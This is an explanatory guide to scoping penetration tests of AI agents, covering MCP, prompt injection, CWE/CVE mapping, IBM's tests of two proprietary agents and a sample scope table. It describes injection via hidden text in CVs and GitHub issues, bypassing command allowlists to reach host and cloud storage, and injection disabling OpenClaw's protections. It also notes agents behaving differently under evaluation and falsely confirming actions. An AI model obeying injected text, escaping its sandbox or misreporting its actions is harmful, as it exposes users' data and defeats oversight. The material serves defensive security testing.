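# Scoping penetration tests of AI agents with weakness identifiers and CVE evidence

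## Agents, penetration tests and the names given to security flaws

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a file reader, a shell or a payment API. Organisations that give agents access to mailboxes, source code or customer records need to know how an attacker might abuse that access. One way to find out is a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within agreed limits, to find and demonstrate flaws.

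Before the test begins, the tester and the client agree on a written scope that sets out which components the tester may attack, what kind of attacker to imitate and which flaws to look for. Two public catalogues help them choose the flaws. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, is a numbered list of types of mistake in design, code or configuration. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a register of known vulnerabilities in named products. Both are older than today's language models and suit the conventional code around a model better than the model's own behaviour, so a tester has to know which part of an agent does what.

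### One request, step by step

For example, an employee might ask a recruiting department's agent to read the applications in a shared folder and draft a shortlist. The software around the model assembles a text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the employee's request. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured message that names the file reader and the folder to list. A program outside the model carries out the call and returns the file names. The software adds them to the text, and from this longer text the model produces a call to read the first application. The loop continues until the model writes a shortlist instead of another call.

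Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, describe much the same cycle and contrast it with conventional applications, which follow call sequences fixed by their programmers. In an agent, the model decides at run time which tools to chain together and writes the arguments for each call, so a tester can't find every path a request can take by reading the code.

Outside content enters this loop through the user's message and, less visibly, through every tool result. The applications in the folder come from strangers, and the model reads them in the same stream of text as the employee's request. Outside content can also enter through tool descriptions, which a third party may have written.

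The model only produces text. When the program executes a tool call, the tool acts with the privileges of the account it runs under. The tool servers that Kumar and colleagues studied run with the privileges of their host process, and may reach local files, stored secrets and internal services for which they hold credentials. If the recruiting agent's file reader can open the payroll folder, anyone who can influence the model's next call may be able to open it too. The same product can be fairly harmless in one company and dangerous in another, so a test usually targets an agent deployment, meaning the agent as one organisation runs it, with its model, tools, data, permissions and hosting.

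### Hosts, clients and servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software development kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds inflate such counts, so the figure is better evidence of developers' habits than of the number of deployments.

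The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user runs, and the protocol's documentation gives Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as an example. The host holds the full conversation, coordinates the model, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy. A server offers tools or data, from the user's machine or over the internet. The host creates one client for each server, and that client communicates with no other server. In the recruiting example, one server might expose the shared folder and another might send mail.

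Under the protocol's design principles, a server receives only the context it needs and can see neither the whole conversation nor the other servers. But the host gathers material from all the servers for the model to read, so text from the folder server can shape a call to the mail server even though the two never communicate. Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for controlling these interactions, and a test can show whether a particular host does so. A server can also answer a call by requesting more input. The client may forward that request to the model, which gives outside text another way to reach it.

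The July 2026 version also removed sessions and made the protocol stateless, so each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities. A server that needs to remember something between calls can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The Model Context Protocol maintainers prefer this to state hidden in the transport, because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to the next. However, an attacker who can steer the model may also be able to control which handle it passes, so test plans written for the session-based protocol need revision.

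### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent. In indirect injection, the attacker places them in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a job applicant who adds a hidden instruction to a CV, telling the recruiting system to approve the candidate. The model may treat this text as a command, while the employee who asked for the shortlist sees nothing odd.

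The cause is that a prompt, unlike a database query, has no grammar that lets a programmer keep commands separate from data. MITRE's catalogue entry for this weakness, *CWE-1427*, describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish from the developer's directives. Its example is a small program that asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker types an extra instruction after a number, and the model obeys it too. As a fix, the entry suggests accepting only input that consists of "CWE-" followed by digits.

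That repair works because the expected input has a rigid form. A CV is free text, and no filter can reject every sentence that might read as an instruction while letting ordinary prose through. MITRE nevertheless rates sanitising user-controllable input as highly effective. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more sceptical. It treats detection, special training and marking data as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. It suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can talk it into misusing. For agents that read free text, the NCSC's view seems safer to plan a test around because it directs attention to what the agent could do once an injection succeeds.

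How often this happens in practice is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, although recorded incidents remain relatively few. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement rather than a count of losses.

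### Penetration tests, scans, reviews and red-teaming

The standard American description of a penetration test is older than agents but still usable. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways around a system's security features. The test has four phases, starting with planning, in which the parties settle the rules and goals and management gives its approval. In the discovery phase, the testers gather information and look for possible vulnerabilities, which they try to exploit in the attack phase. Access gained in an attack often leads to more discovery. Reporting, the fourth phase, runs alongside the other three. Most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that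 give more access than any one would alone. This suits agents well, since a harmless-looking document and an over-privileged file reader become serious only in combination.

A vulnerability scan is narrower than a penetration test. The scanner identifies the software on a machine and compares it with a database of known vulnerabilities. Scarfone and colleagues call scanning relatively fast, but warn that it has a high false positive rate and misses problems that appear only when several flaws combine. A scanner only reports possible vulnerabilities, which a penetration tester can confirm by exploiting them.

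A code review examines the source without attacking the running system, and much of that work is now automatic. Kumar and colleagues ran static analysers, programs that inspect code without executing it, over 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python. They found at least one CWE-type weakness in 191 servers, and path traversal, which lets a request reach files outside its permitted folder, in 82. These results are a good reason to put file tools in scope. They don't show that an attacker could exploit any given server, because the analysers only matched patterns in code. The study also left prompt injection's effect on the model outside its threat model. A penetration test starts from such findings and tries to make the agent trigger the flaws.

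Testers, however, work under limits on time and method that real attackers ignore. Scarfone and colleagues also consider testing less likely than reviews of documents and settings to uncover weaknesses in policy and configuration. They recommend combining the two in many cases.

Model red-teaming usually means probing a model, which may have no tools, with adversarial prompts to see whether it will produce output that its developer wants to prevent, such as dangerous advice. A penetration test of an agent checks whether an attacker can reach data or actions that the deployment should protect. Usage varies, however. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from the audit firm Schellman, treats "AI Red Teaming" as another name for a penetration test. A buyer who receives a "red-team report" should therefore check what the testers attacked. Schellman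 also advises clients to have testers demonstrate the full impact of a finding within the agreed scope, and reminds them that ordinary web flaws still count when an application gains an AI feature.

Older advice on how often to run penetration tests does not suit agents. MITRE recommends testing for prompt injection each time a new model comes into use or the model's weights change, whereas in 2008 Scarfone and colleagues thought an annual penetration test might be enough, given the cost and the risk of disruption. MITRE also recommends running the same test case several times, because a model can give different answers to identical input, so one failed injection is weak evidence that the next will fail.

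### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit

Security writing often uses "weakness" and "vulnerability" as synonyms, as the 2008 guide's glossary does, but the two catalogues depend on distinguishing them. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to introducing vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

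Suppose a file tool should read from only one folder but accepts any path. This type of mistake is a weakness, numbered CWE-22. If version 1.2 of an invented product, FolderReader, contains the mistake, that version has a vulnerability. The vulnerability may receive a CVE record, a public entry with an identifier, the affected versions and references. The exploit is a request crafted to use the flaw to read a file outside the folder. An attack is an attempt to use the exploit against a real deployment, and it may fail. If the attacker obtains the company's payroll file, the company has an incident.

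| Term | In the file-tool example | Catalogue that names it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A file tool accepts any path | CWE (CWE-22, path traversal) |
| Vulnerability | That flaw in FolderReader 1.2 | CVE, if someone reports it and it receives a record |
| Exploit | The crafted request for a file outside the folder | Neither |
| Attack | An attempt to use the request against one company | Neither |
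| Incident | The payroll file reaches the attacker | Neither |

Accepting any path is a mistake only because the tool should have stayed inside one folder. It would not be a mistake in a tool meant to read the whole disk, although giving such a tool to a recruiting agent may be a very poor decision.

An attacker may exploit an agent's file tool without using it directly. For example, hidden text in a CV can lead the model to request a forbidden path. Prompt injection delivers the exploit, and path traversal lets it succeed. MITRE calls linked weaknesses a "chain" when one creates the conditions for the next. Its real examples for CWE-1427 include a framework in which prompt injection let an attacker make the service fetch data from any web address. The right CWE number isn't always obvious, and MITRE cautions in the same entry that the root cause of an indirect injection may be a different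 weakness.

A single record can connect the two catalogues. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes a CVE record for GitLab, a platform for managing source code. The record lists the affected versions, among them those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, and assigns the flaw to CWE-1427. A tester who finds GitLab 17.5 in a deployment can look up that known flaw and also look for the same type of mistake in the tested company's own code, for which no CVE record is likely to exist.

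Testers can use a CWE entry to look for a kind of flaw in any product, and a CVE record to check whether the version they are testing has a known flaw.

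## Deciding what is in and out of scope

Before consulting either catalogue, the tester and the client need to decide which of the agent's components to test, which attackers to imitate, which harms to demonstrate, what access and knowledge to give the tester, and what limits to set on the test.

The standard guidance on these choices predates agents. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), separates the scope, or what testers will test, from the rules of engagement, or how they will test it. Scarfone and colleagues say the plan should identify permitted systems by network address, list forbidden systems just as precisely, and state prohibited activities unambiguously. This works well for a network of servers, but an agent can become a very different target at the same address when someone connects it to a mailbox or the vendor replaces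 its model.

### Components, attackers and harms

ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, published guidance on agents in 2026 with five partner agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance lists an agent's parts as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. OWASP's *AI security testing* groups the targets of a penetration test into the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and communication between agents.

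The scope should describe each part as well as list it. For each tool, it should record the account the tool runs under and what that account can read, change or send. For memory, it should record who can add to it, who later receives the stored text and how long the text lasts. For a connector, which is a stored authorisation to use an outside service such as a customer database, it should name the person or company whose account the connector opens. For the model, it should record the version, system prompt and settings. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a blog post by the practitioner devansh, recommends listing every component with its owner, version and environment. The owner is easy to leave out, but it determines whose permission the tester needs.

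Schellman's 2024 scoping questions are still useful for scoping the model. They cover whether the client calls an established provider's API, hosts a model itself or has fine-tuned one, but not tool permissions or memory, where much of an agent's risk lies. The scope should include those and the paths between components. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation* warns that testing the parts of a multi-agent system in isolation misses failures at the boundaries between them. AWS sells a testing product on the same page, but the point is sound and also applies to a single agent with several tools.

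"External attacker" is too vague a description for an agent test, because the attacker may only have to write something that the agent will read later. "A customer who can comment on tickets and has no other account" is better, because the tester then knows where the hostile text may go.

Under PTES, every test should pursue a goal tied to the client's business, and finding unpatched systems is not the purpose. Schellman likewise suggests that clients ask what the worst outcome would be for them. For an agent, the most useful harms to test for are events outside the model, such as a record leaving the company or a payment going out. A model may generate a false confirmation that it sent a file, so the tester should check the tool's log or the destination. OWASP also considers detection there generally more effective than scanning the model's output.

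Proving that a harm is possible without causing it is harder with an AI agent than in a conventional test. PTES suggests that testers show they reached a database by taking screenshots of its structure and permissions without opening the records. With an agent, a document's contents enter the model's context as soon as the file reader returns them, and if a vendor hosts the model, the contents also leave the company. Testers can avoid this problem by planting records with recognisable fake contents.

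The Cloud Security Alliance's 2025 *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* sorts threats to agents into twelve categories, including interference with physical systems, resource exhaustion and actions that leave no usable trace. The list is useful for checking whether a scope has missed any harms. But few agents face all twelve, and a short test that samples every category may well demonstrate none of them convincingly.

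### Access, realism and limits

White-box testers can read the source code, while black-box testers see only what an outsider would see. According to PTES, full or partial white-box access may give clients more value, although they sometimes prefer black-box tests because these seem more realistic. The case for white-box access is stronger for agents, because a tester who works only through the chat window can't tell whether a permission check blocked a failed attack or the model happened to refuse. OWASP recommends bypassing the model and sending crafted tool calls directly to the access controls, because prompt injection can override a rule that exists only in the system prompt.

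Scarfone and colleagues advise testing a copy of the production system, with false personal data, where a test could expose the real data, but warn that differences between the two environments can hide vulnerabilities. OWASP recommends giving the copy the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production. ASD's ACSC and its partners caution that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so fake tickets in the test data should look like ordinary ones.

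The rules of engagement cover the remaining limits. Scarfone and colleagues' template includes named contacts, hours, permitted equipment, data handling, a signature page, criteria for halting the test, and the procedure for resuming it, which is easy to forget.

Exclusions are harder to enforce on an agent because the tester controls the input but the model chooses the action. Hostile text meant to make the agent read a planted file might instead make it email a real customer. Putting the mail server on an exclude list restrains only the tester, so the client has to enforce the exclusion technically, for example by removing a credential, blocking outbound connections or replacing the mail tool with a substitute that records messages without sending them. Each of these changes makes the test copy less like production, so the test report should mention it.

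Rules for testing agents should also cap spending on model calls, require testers to clear the agent's memory afterwards, and specify who will act as the human approver. If the tester approves every action, the test shows what happens after a careless approval but not whether real staff would notice the attack. OWASP suggests testing the approval step too, for instance by checking whether urgent wording or a long run of requests makes the reviewer less careful. It also says testers should list untested areas in the report, since readers may otherwise assume that no problems were found there.

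### Two tests of proprietary agents

Published scopes for commercial agents are rare. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary products.

The first product helps developers fix bugs on GitHub, a site where they share code and discuss problems in threads called issues. When a developer adds a special tag to an issue, the product receives the issue, its comments and a copy of the repository (the project's store of code). One or more agents find the bug and suggest a fix, and a judging module picks the final answer. If the developer has enabled editing, further agents write code changes for a person to approve. The product ran on open-source models that its developers hosted themselves.

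Eykholt and colleagues defined two attackers by their permissions. A contributor could read code and open issues but needed someone else to apply the tag. An owner could also change code in a repository registered with the assistant, apply tags and approve changes. The attacker might insert flawed code into other people's repositories, plant a weakness there that would surface in downstream projects, or extract confidential information from them. The attacker might also run code or steal credentials on the platform that hosted the assistant.

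The team assumed that attackers saw only the assistant's outputs. The testers received the source code and an infrastructure diagram, and worked on a copy in an isolated pre-production environment. They say that this access sped up the analysis but that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information. This arrangement is worth imitating because the tester's knowledge can be set separately from the attacker's. A tester can use the source code to find an attack, then demonstrate it with only a contributor's permissions.

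A contributor could cause both kinds of harm. The assistant often trusted false error reports in issues, even though they didn't match the code, which let the attacker steer the proposed fix. The attacker could use formatting to hide the instructions from people viewing the issue while leaving them in the text that the model read. The assistant also gave detailed feedback on failed attempts, so an attacker could practise in a private repository before targeting a valuable one.

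The assistant's terminal tool accepted only certain commands, but some of them had lesser-known features that could launch others. The testers used these features to run code on the host and open a connection to an outside server. They could then reach cloud storage that held copies of other subscribed repositories. A scope limited to the model's answers would have missed most of this. Given the access to storage, it also seems worth checking before any test begins whether a supposedly isolated copy still holds credentials for systems outside the scope.

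Three of the developers' assumptions failed. They told the testers that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", although the user might not be able to see the instructions. They matched command text against lists, which did not account for everything a permitted command could do. They also trusted cloud infrastructure that had served ordinary applications well, but its monitoring did not flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

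The second product let users of an AI service build agents from ready-made tools and publish them at a public address. The attacker was a legitimate user. Eykholt and colleagues looked for ways to escape the agent's environment or reach resources that the agent should not have. They excluded the case in which the user simply deploys a malicious agent, because it would not reveal a flaw in the platform.

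That exclusion shaped what counted as a finding. The platform permitted users to run their own Python code, so the important findings concerned what that code could reach. The container, which was meant to be a closed environment for running programs, allowed unrestricted outbound connections and held certificates and details of internal services. Its storage also persisted between sessions, so one user might be able to read files left by another. The model identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let users run custom tools without involving the model. The developers had kept restrictions light because they assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent to serious use.

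The exclusion seems reasonable for a test of the platform's isolation, but it leaves out the risk to people who visit a malicious agent at its public address. The platform's owner would need to assess that risk another way.

Eykholt and colleagues also set out to evaluate whether agent security has improved since 2025, but their evidence is thin. They did not retest either of the two proprietary products, but instead reviewed the design and code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as of February 2026. They found layered defences, including lists of approved users and isolated environments for tools. However, the main session ran outside such an environment by default, usually with all the user's privileges, and the permission rules were complicated and easy to get wrong. They argue that an injected instruction could in theory make OpenClaw rewrite its own settings and switch off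 its protections. The review suggests that at least one prominent project takes these risks seriously, but it can't show whether the proprietary products, or agents in general, have become safer.

### Who can authorise the test

IBM's testers had the product teams' cooperation, but many agents depend on services that belong to several companies, and a client can't give permission on behalf of the others. PTES stresses this and also advises testers to check the law in each country where the servers are located. Scarfone and colleagues say that the owner of a third-party network must usually consent in writing, and they recommend involving legal advisers in any penetration test.

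In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence for a person to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who has that right. The offence does not require logging in, so writing a ticket to make another company's agent fetch a private file would probably qualify. The Act also covers unauthorised acts that intentionally or recklessly impair a computer's operation.

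The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them. The Act separately prohibits intentionally causing damage without authorisation by sending a program or command. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. Under both countries' laws, testers don't have permission to attack a system just because an agent's credentials can open it.

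When a vendor hosts the model, the client can authorise tests of its own prompts, tools and handling of the model's output, but only the vendor can authorise an attack on the service behind the API. An older version of Microsoft's *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement* tells customers to test only their own assets, because they often share infrastructure with others. A later version includes Copilot and Microsoft's other generative AI services among the products it covers, and makes testers responsible for damage caused by breaking the rules. Microsoft now has a single framework for all forms of security testing of its online services, so the scope should cite the version in force when testing begins. The client should also check whether the vendor's usage terms allow hostile prompts, since the vendor may not be able to tell a test from an attack.

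A researcher who wants to attack the vendor's product itself may instead be able to use a bug bounty programme. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* invites eligible researchers to look for vulnerabilities in Copilot, pays from $100 to $30,000 for qualifying reports and offers a legal safe harbour under its terms. Reading that invitation as permission to attack another company's Copilot deployment would be unwise.

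A customer's connector to software as a service (SaaS), which a provider runs and customers use online, can involve three parties. Suppose an agent vendor commissions a test, and one of its customers has connected the agent to a sales database hosted by a SaaS provider. The customer controls its account and records, and the provider controls the service. Testing policies can vary even within one provider. AWS's *Penetration Testing* permits customers to test certain services under its policy, but AWS doesn't let customers run penetration tests on Connect Customer, its contact-centre service. If the provider doesn't allow testing, the tester can connect the agent to a substitute that accepts the same calls and returns invented records. This shows what the agent would have requested, but not whether the real service would have refused the requests.

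Whether a third-party MCP server is in scope depends on who runs it. If the client runs an open-source server on its own machine, the client can normally authorise attacks on that copy. If the server's author runs it as an online service, attacking it requires the author's consent, even when the code is identical. Without that consent, the testers can still check whether the agent resists a malicious server by setting up their own MCP server that returns hostile text.

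Testing shared memory may need consent from others besides the client, even when the client owns the database. Text planted during a test may resurface in a real user's session weeks later, and a search may return another customer's records. Scarfone and colleagues say that all organisations sharing a system should approve the plan. If a provider hosts the memory, its testing policy also applies. The simplest solution is usually to create two test customers in a separate database and check whether one can read or influence the other's memory. OWASP recommends confirming that a deletion also takes effect in the search index and any cache, which testers can check during clean-up.

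A vendor may also update the model during the test. The client's consent to test its own agent probably still holds, but a letter that names one model version creates needless doubt, as does a vendor policy that treats preview models differently. Scarfone and colleagues expect testers to get permission, normally in writing, before they depart from the plan. The update is a bigger problem for the evidence, because an attack that failed against the old model may succeed against the new one. The client should fix the version if the vendor allows it, and the testers should record the version with every run. If the version changes anyway, the testers should pause, repeat a sample of earlier attacks and keep the two sets of results apart.

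### An example deployment

A hypothetical company sells online-shop software. Its coding agent reads issue tickets, which customers can open and comment on. A developer starts a run by assigning a ticket to the agent. The agent searches its memory for notes on similar problems, examines the code and posts a suggested fix as a comment that the customer can see. The agent has no other way to send information out.

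The agent examines the code through mcp-server-git, an open-source MCP server for Git, the system that stores the code and its history. The company runs version 2025.9.25 on its own machine and has set the server to work only in the shop repository, but the server's account can also read a deployment repository, which contains passwords. The agent keeps its notes in a vector database, which retrieves text by similarity of meaning, and every run shares them. A vendor supplies the model through an API. The company hosts everything else, including the ticket tracker.

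According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, versions before 2025.12.17 did not check that later tool calls stayed inside the configured repository. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the same versions that lets crafted arguments overwrite files. The flaw in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) affects only versions before 2025.9.25, so the company has avoided it. None of these records shows whether a customer's ticket could lead this agent to make the harmful calls, so the company commissions a test with the following scope statement.

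| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Components | The agent program and system prompt; its connection to the ticket tracker; mcp-server-git 2025.9.25 and its account; the memory database; the agent's use of the model API, at the version and settings now in production |
| Attackers | A customer who can open and comment on tickets; a developer who can use the agent but has no right to read the deployment repository |
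| Harms to demonstrate | Planted text from the deployment repository appears in a ticket comment; a ticket makes the agent overwrite a planted file outside the shop repository; one customer's ticket leaves text in memory that changes the answer to another customer |
| Access and knowledge | Testers may read the code, prompts, settings and logs. Each demonstrated attack must start with an attacker's permissions. Testers may also call the git server directly but must report those results separately |
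| Limits | Testers use a copy in a separate cloud account, with invented tickets, passwords and code. The copy can reach nothing outside that account except the model API. A tester plays the developer who assigns tickets. Testing stops if real data appears, the copy contacts any other address, the API bill reaches the agreed cap or the model version changes. The company then decides in writing whether to resume. It deletes the copy and its memory at the end |
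| Exclusions | The vendor's model service and its other customers; the production system; attempts to overload any service; deception of staff; offensive or inaccurate answers that cause none of the listed harms; a developer's misuse of access that they already hold |
| Retest triggers | A new model version or changed settings; a changed system prompt; a new tool or wider permissions; an upgrade of mcp-server-git; a change in who can write tickets or share memory; a new CVE record for a listed component; a fix for any finding |

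In the test copy of the second repository, the server account keeps its excessive permission, and the passwords are fake. The company could remove the account's access before the test, which would be sensible, but the testers would then learn nothing about the risk it has been running. If an attack succeeds, the company should both upgrade the server and remove the permission, since either change alone would leave it dependent on a single safeguard.

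The exclusion for developers follows the same reasoning as IBM's exclusion of deliberately malicious agents. Copying code that a developer may already read is out of scope because it does not expose a flaw in the agent. The test still covers attacks in which a developer uses the agent to read the deployment repository, since this gives them access they did not already have.

The records differ slightly on which version contains the fix. In OSV's entry, the republished description recommends moving to 2025.12.17 once it is released, but the package range lists 2025.12.18 as the first fixed version. GitLab's advisory database also lists 2025.12.18 for the file-overwriting flaw. The company should therefore install 2025.12.18 or later and have the testers repeat the original attacks against it.

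Most triggers don't require a full retest. After a prompt change, the testers might rerun the ticket attacks. If the agent gained a new mail tool, they would have to reconsider which harms to test for, because the tool would give it another way to send information out. Scarfone and colleagues recommend retesting applications after significant modifications or changes in the threat environment. For an agent, a one-line edit to the system prompt can be a significant modification, so the person who approves such edits needs a copy of the trigger list.

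## Which weakness classes to test

The scope for the example deployment lists the harms that testers should try to demonstrate, such as a customer's ticket making the agent reveal text from the deployment repository, but not the mistakes that could make them possible. CWE contained 956 types of mistake in late October 2026, including many that concern chips or computer memory, so testers have to choose the few that matter for an agent.

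### How specific a test target should be

CWE describes weaknesses at four main levels. A pillar is the most abstract. A class is still very general and usually doesn't depend on a particular language or technology. A base weakness is also mostly independent of technology, but MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines it as having enough detail to provide specific methods of detection and prevention. A variant applies to a certain type of product, typically one that uses a particular language or technology. One branch of the catalogue shows how the tester's question becomes more specific:

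| Level | Example | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Improper neutralization (CWE-707) | Does any part of the product pass on data without making it safe? |
| Class | Injection (CWE-74) | Can outside text change how another component interprets a message? |
| Base | Code injection (CWE-94) | Can text in a ticket change the code that the agent's charting tool builds and runs? |
| Variant | Eval injection (CWE-95) | Does the charting tool pass the model's text to a function that executes strings as code? |

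Base entries are the better default. A base entry points to an input, a component and a result that would count as a flaw, which is enough to write a test case. A pillar gives the tester no obvious place to start and no way to tell when the work is done. Variants help testers who can search the source code for a risky function, but a tester who sees only the agent's replies may not be able to tell which variant is present.

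MITRE also favours the lower levels for labelling vulnerabilities. Each CWE entry has a mapping note that states whether people may use its number for the root cause of a real vulnerability. Under these notes, base is a preferred level, and views and categories, which only collect weaknesses for browsing, are prohibited. In MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the CWE team says that choosing overly broad entries is a common problem, and advises people to focus on the underlying weakness and not just its impact.

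"Remote code execution" is an impact, something the attacker gains, but it is easy to mistake for a weakness when writing a scope. Code injection or a missing permission check on a shell tool could lead to it, and these two weaknesses need different tests and repairs.

Some useful entries, such as the class missing authorization (CWE-862), are less specific than a tester would like. The scope can make this entry testable by naming a person, an action and a resource. In the example deployment, the tester would check whether a developer who isn't allowed to read the deployment repository can get the agent to read it for them.

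An agent finding may also need more than one weakness identifier, because a prompt injection often causes damage through a second flaw. If that flaw is an unchecked file path, recording only "prompt injection" would omit the flaw that is probably easier to fix.

### MITRE's list for AI products

MITRE added View 1448, "Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products", in CWE 4.20 on 30 April 2026. A view is a selection of CWE entries for a particular purpose. This one contained 17 weaknesses. Four are specific to AI, and the other 13 also appear in many kinds of ordinary software. Of the four, prompt injection (CWE-1427) matters for nearly every agent.

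CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output, covers products that use a generative model without adequately checking its output against their security, content or privacy policy. An agent's tool calls are model output, so this includes a program that executes whatever call the model produces. Testers can check for this weakness by replacing the model with a small program that always returns a forbidden call, then seeing whether the rest of the agent carries it out. They don't have to persuade the model to misbehave, and the test produces the same result every time, which is rare in agent testing. However, the entry is very broad. If the unchecked output is a file path that leads outside its permitted folder, path traversal is a more informative label.

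CWE-1434 concerns inference parameters, the settings that control how a model generates output. Temperature, for example, affects how random the output is. The weakness is a configuration that produces "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs", which is hard to test for unless the client has already decided what rate is acceptable. For most penetration tests, it is enough to record the production settings, use the same ones in the test copy and check whether an outsider can change them.

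CWE-1039 covers products that use automated recognition, for instance of images or sound, and fail to detect or handle an input that someone has altered to make the system recognise the wrong thing. A test of a text-only agent can leave this class out, but a test of an agent that pays invoices from scanned pages should include it, because an attacker might alter a page so that the model reads a different account number from the one a person sees.

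The 13 general weaknesses are older than agents, but each has a plausible place in one:

| General weakness | Where it could appear in an agent |
|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A file tool accepts a path outside its permitted folder |
| Command injection (CWE-77) and OS command injection (CWE-78) | A tool inserts the model's text into a command without making it safe |
| Code injection (CWE-94) and eval injection (CWE-95) | A tool builds program code from the model's text, perhaps to draw a chart |
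| Template injection (CWE-1336) | The software puts outside text into a template, and the template engine executes part of it |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and improper output encoding (CWE-116) | A web page displays the agent's reply, and the reader's browser runs a script hidden in it |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | A tool acts without checking whether the requester has the right to that action |
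| Unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) | A tool's account can do more than its task requires |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | A web-fetching tool accepts an address inside the company's own network |
| Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) | The agent saves an attachment where another program will automatically process it |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | The software loads a saved model or memory file in a format that can run code |

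Dangerous values reach an agent's tools by a different route than in an ordinary web application. In a web application, the attacker types a malicious file path into a form, and the programmer has good reason to distrust it. In an agent, the model writes the path after reading the attacker's text, so the programmer may trust it because it seems to come from the company's own software. Testers should therefore treat every tool argument as something an attacker could have chosen.

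MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name for CWE-250, but the match is only partial. An agent can have excessive privileges, or it can have suitable privileges and use them without asking anyone, which is a different mistake.

View 1448 is a reasonable starting point, but in version 4.20 it omitted some relevant weaknesses. One is SQL injection (CWE-89), which matters for any agent that queries a database. Another is argument injection (CWE-88), in which an attacker adds options to a permitted command; it is the closest match for the file-overwriting flaw in the example deployment's Git server. A third is missing authentication (CWE-306), which applies when anyone who can reach a tool server can use it without proving who they are.

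MITRE expects to revise the list often. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* notes that common AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them, and that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

The same note plays down the distinction between instructions and data, which the NCSC treats as central to prompt injection. CWE classifies weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether the cause is in the design, code, configuration or data. The two positions are compatible because the NCSC is explaining why prompt injection is so hard to prevent, while MITRE is deciding how to label flaws after they are found. A tester needs the NCSC's explanation when planning attacks and MITRE's approach when writing up the results.

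### What changed in CWE 5.0

CWE 5.0, which MITRE released on 28 October 2026, mainly changes the data format. According to its release notes, 1,179 entries had major changes, but "major" includes updates to references and examples, so the definitions changed less than that number suggests.

The AI-specific entries changed little. According to the comparison MITRE published with the release, CWE-1427 received only new or revised examples, CWE-1426 gained notes and structured data, CWE-1039 has a revised description, and CWE-1434 is not among the changed entries. A scope based on these four entries in version 4.20 probably needs no rewriting. But MITRE revised the membership of the general group, so a scope that cites View 1448 should also give the version.

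Some official names are now shorter. CWE-22 no longer has "Path Traversal" in its title, and CWE-918 no longer has the abbreviation "SSRF". A spreadsheet that matches scanner results to test cases by name may stop matching them without showing an error, so testers should match on CWE numbers. MITRE also replaced the term "category" with "grouping" because people confused categories with classes.

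The release deprecated three weaknesses, including CWE-613 (insufficient session expiration). Testers who used CWE-613 for agent credentials that stay valid too long will need another identifier. Organisations whose tools can't yet read the new format can use CWE 4.21, which MITRE released in parallel.

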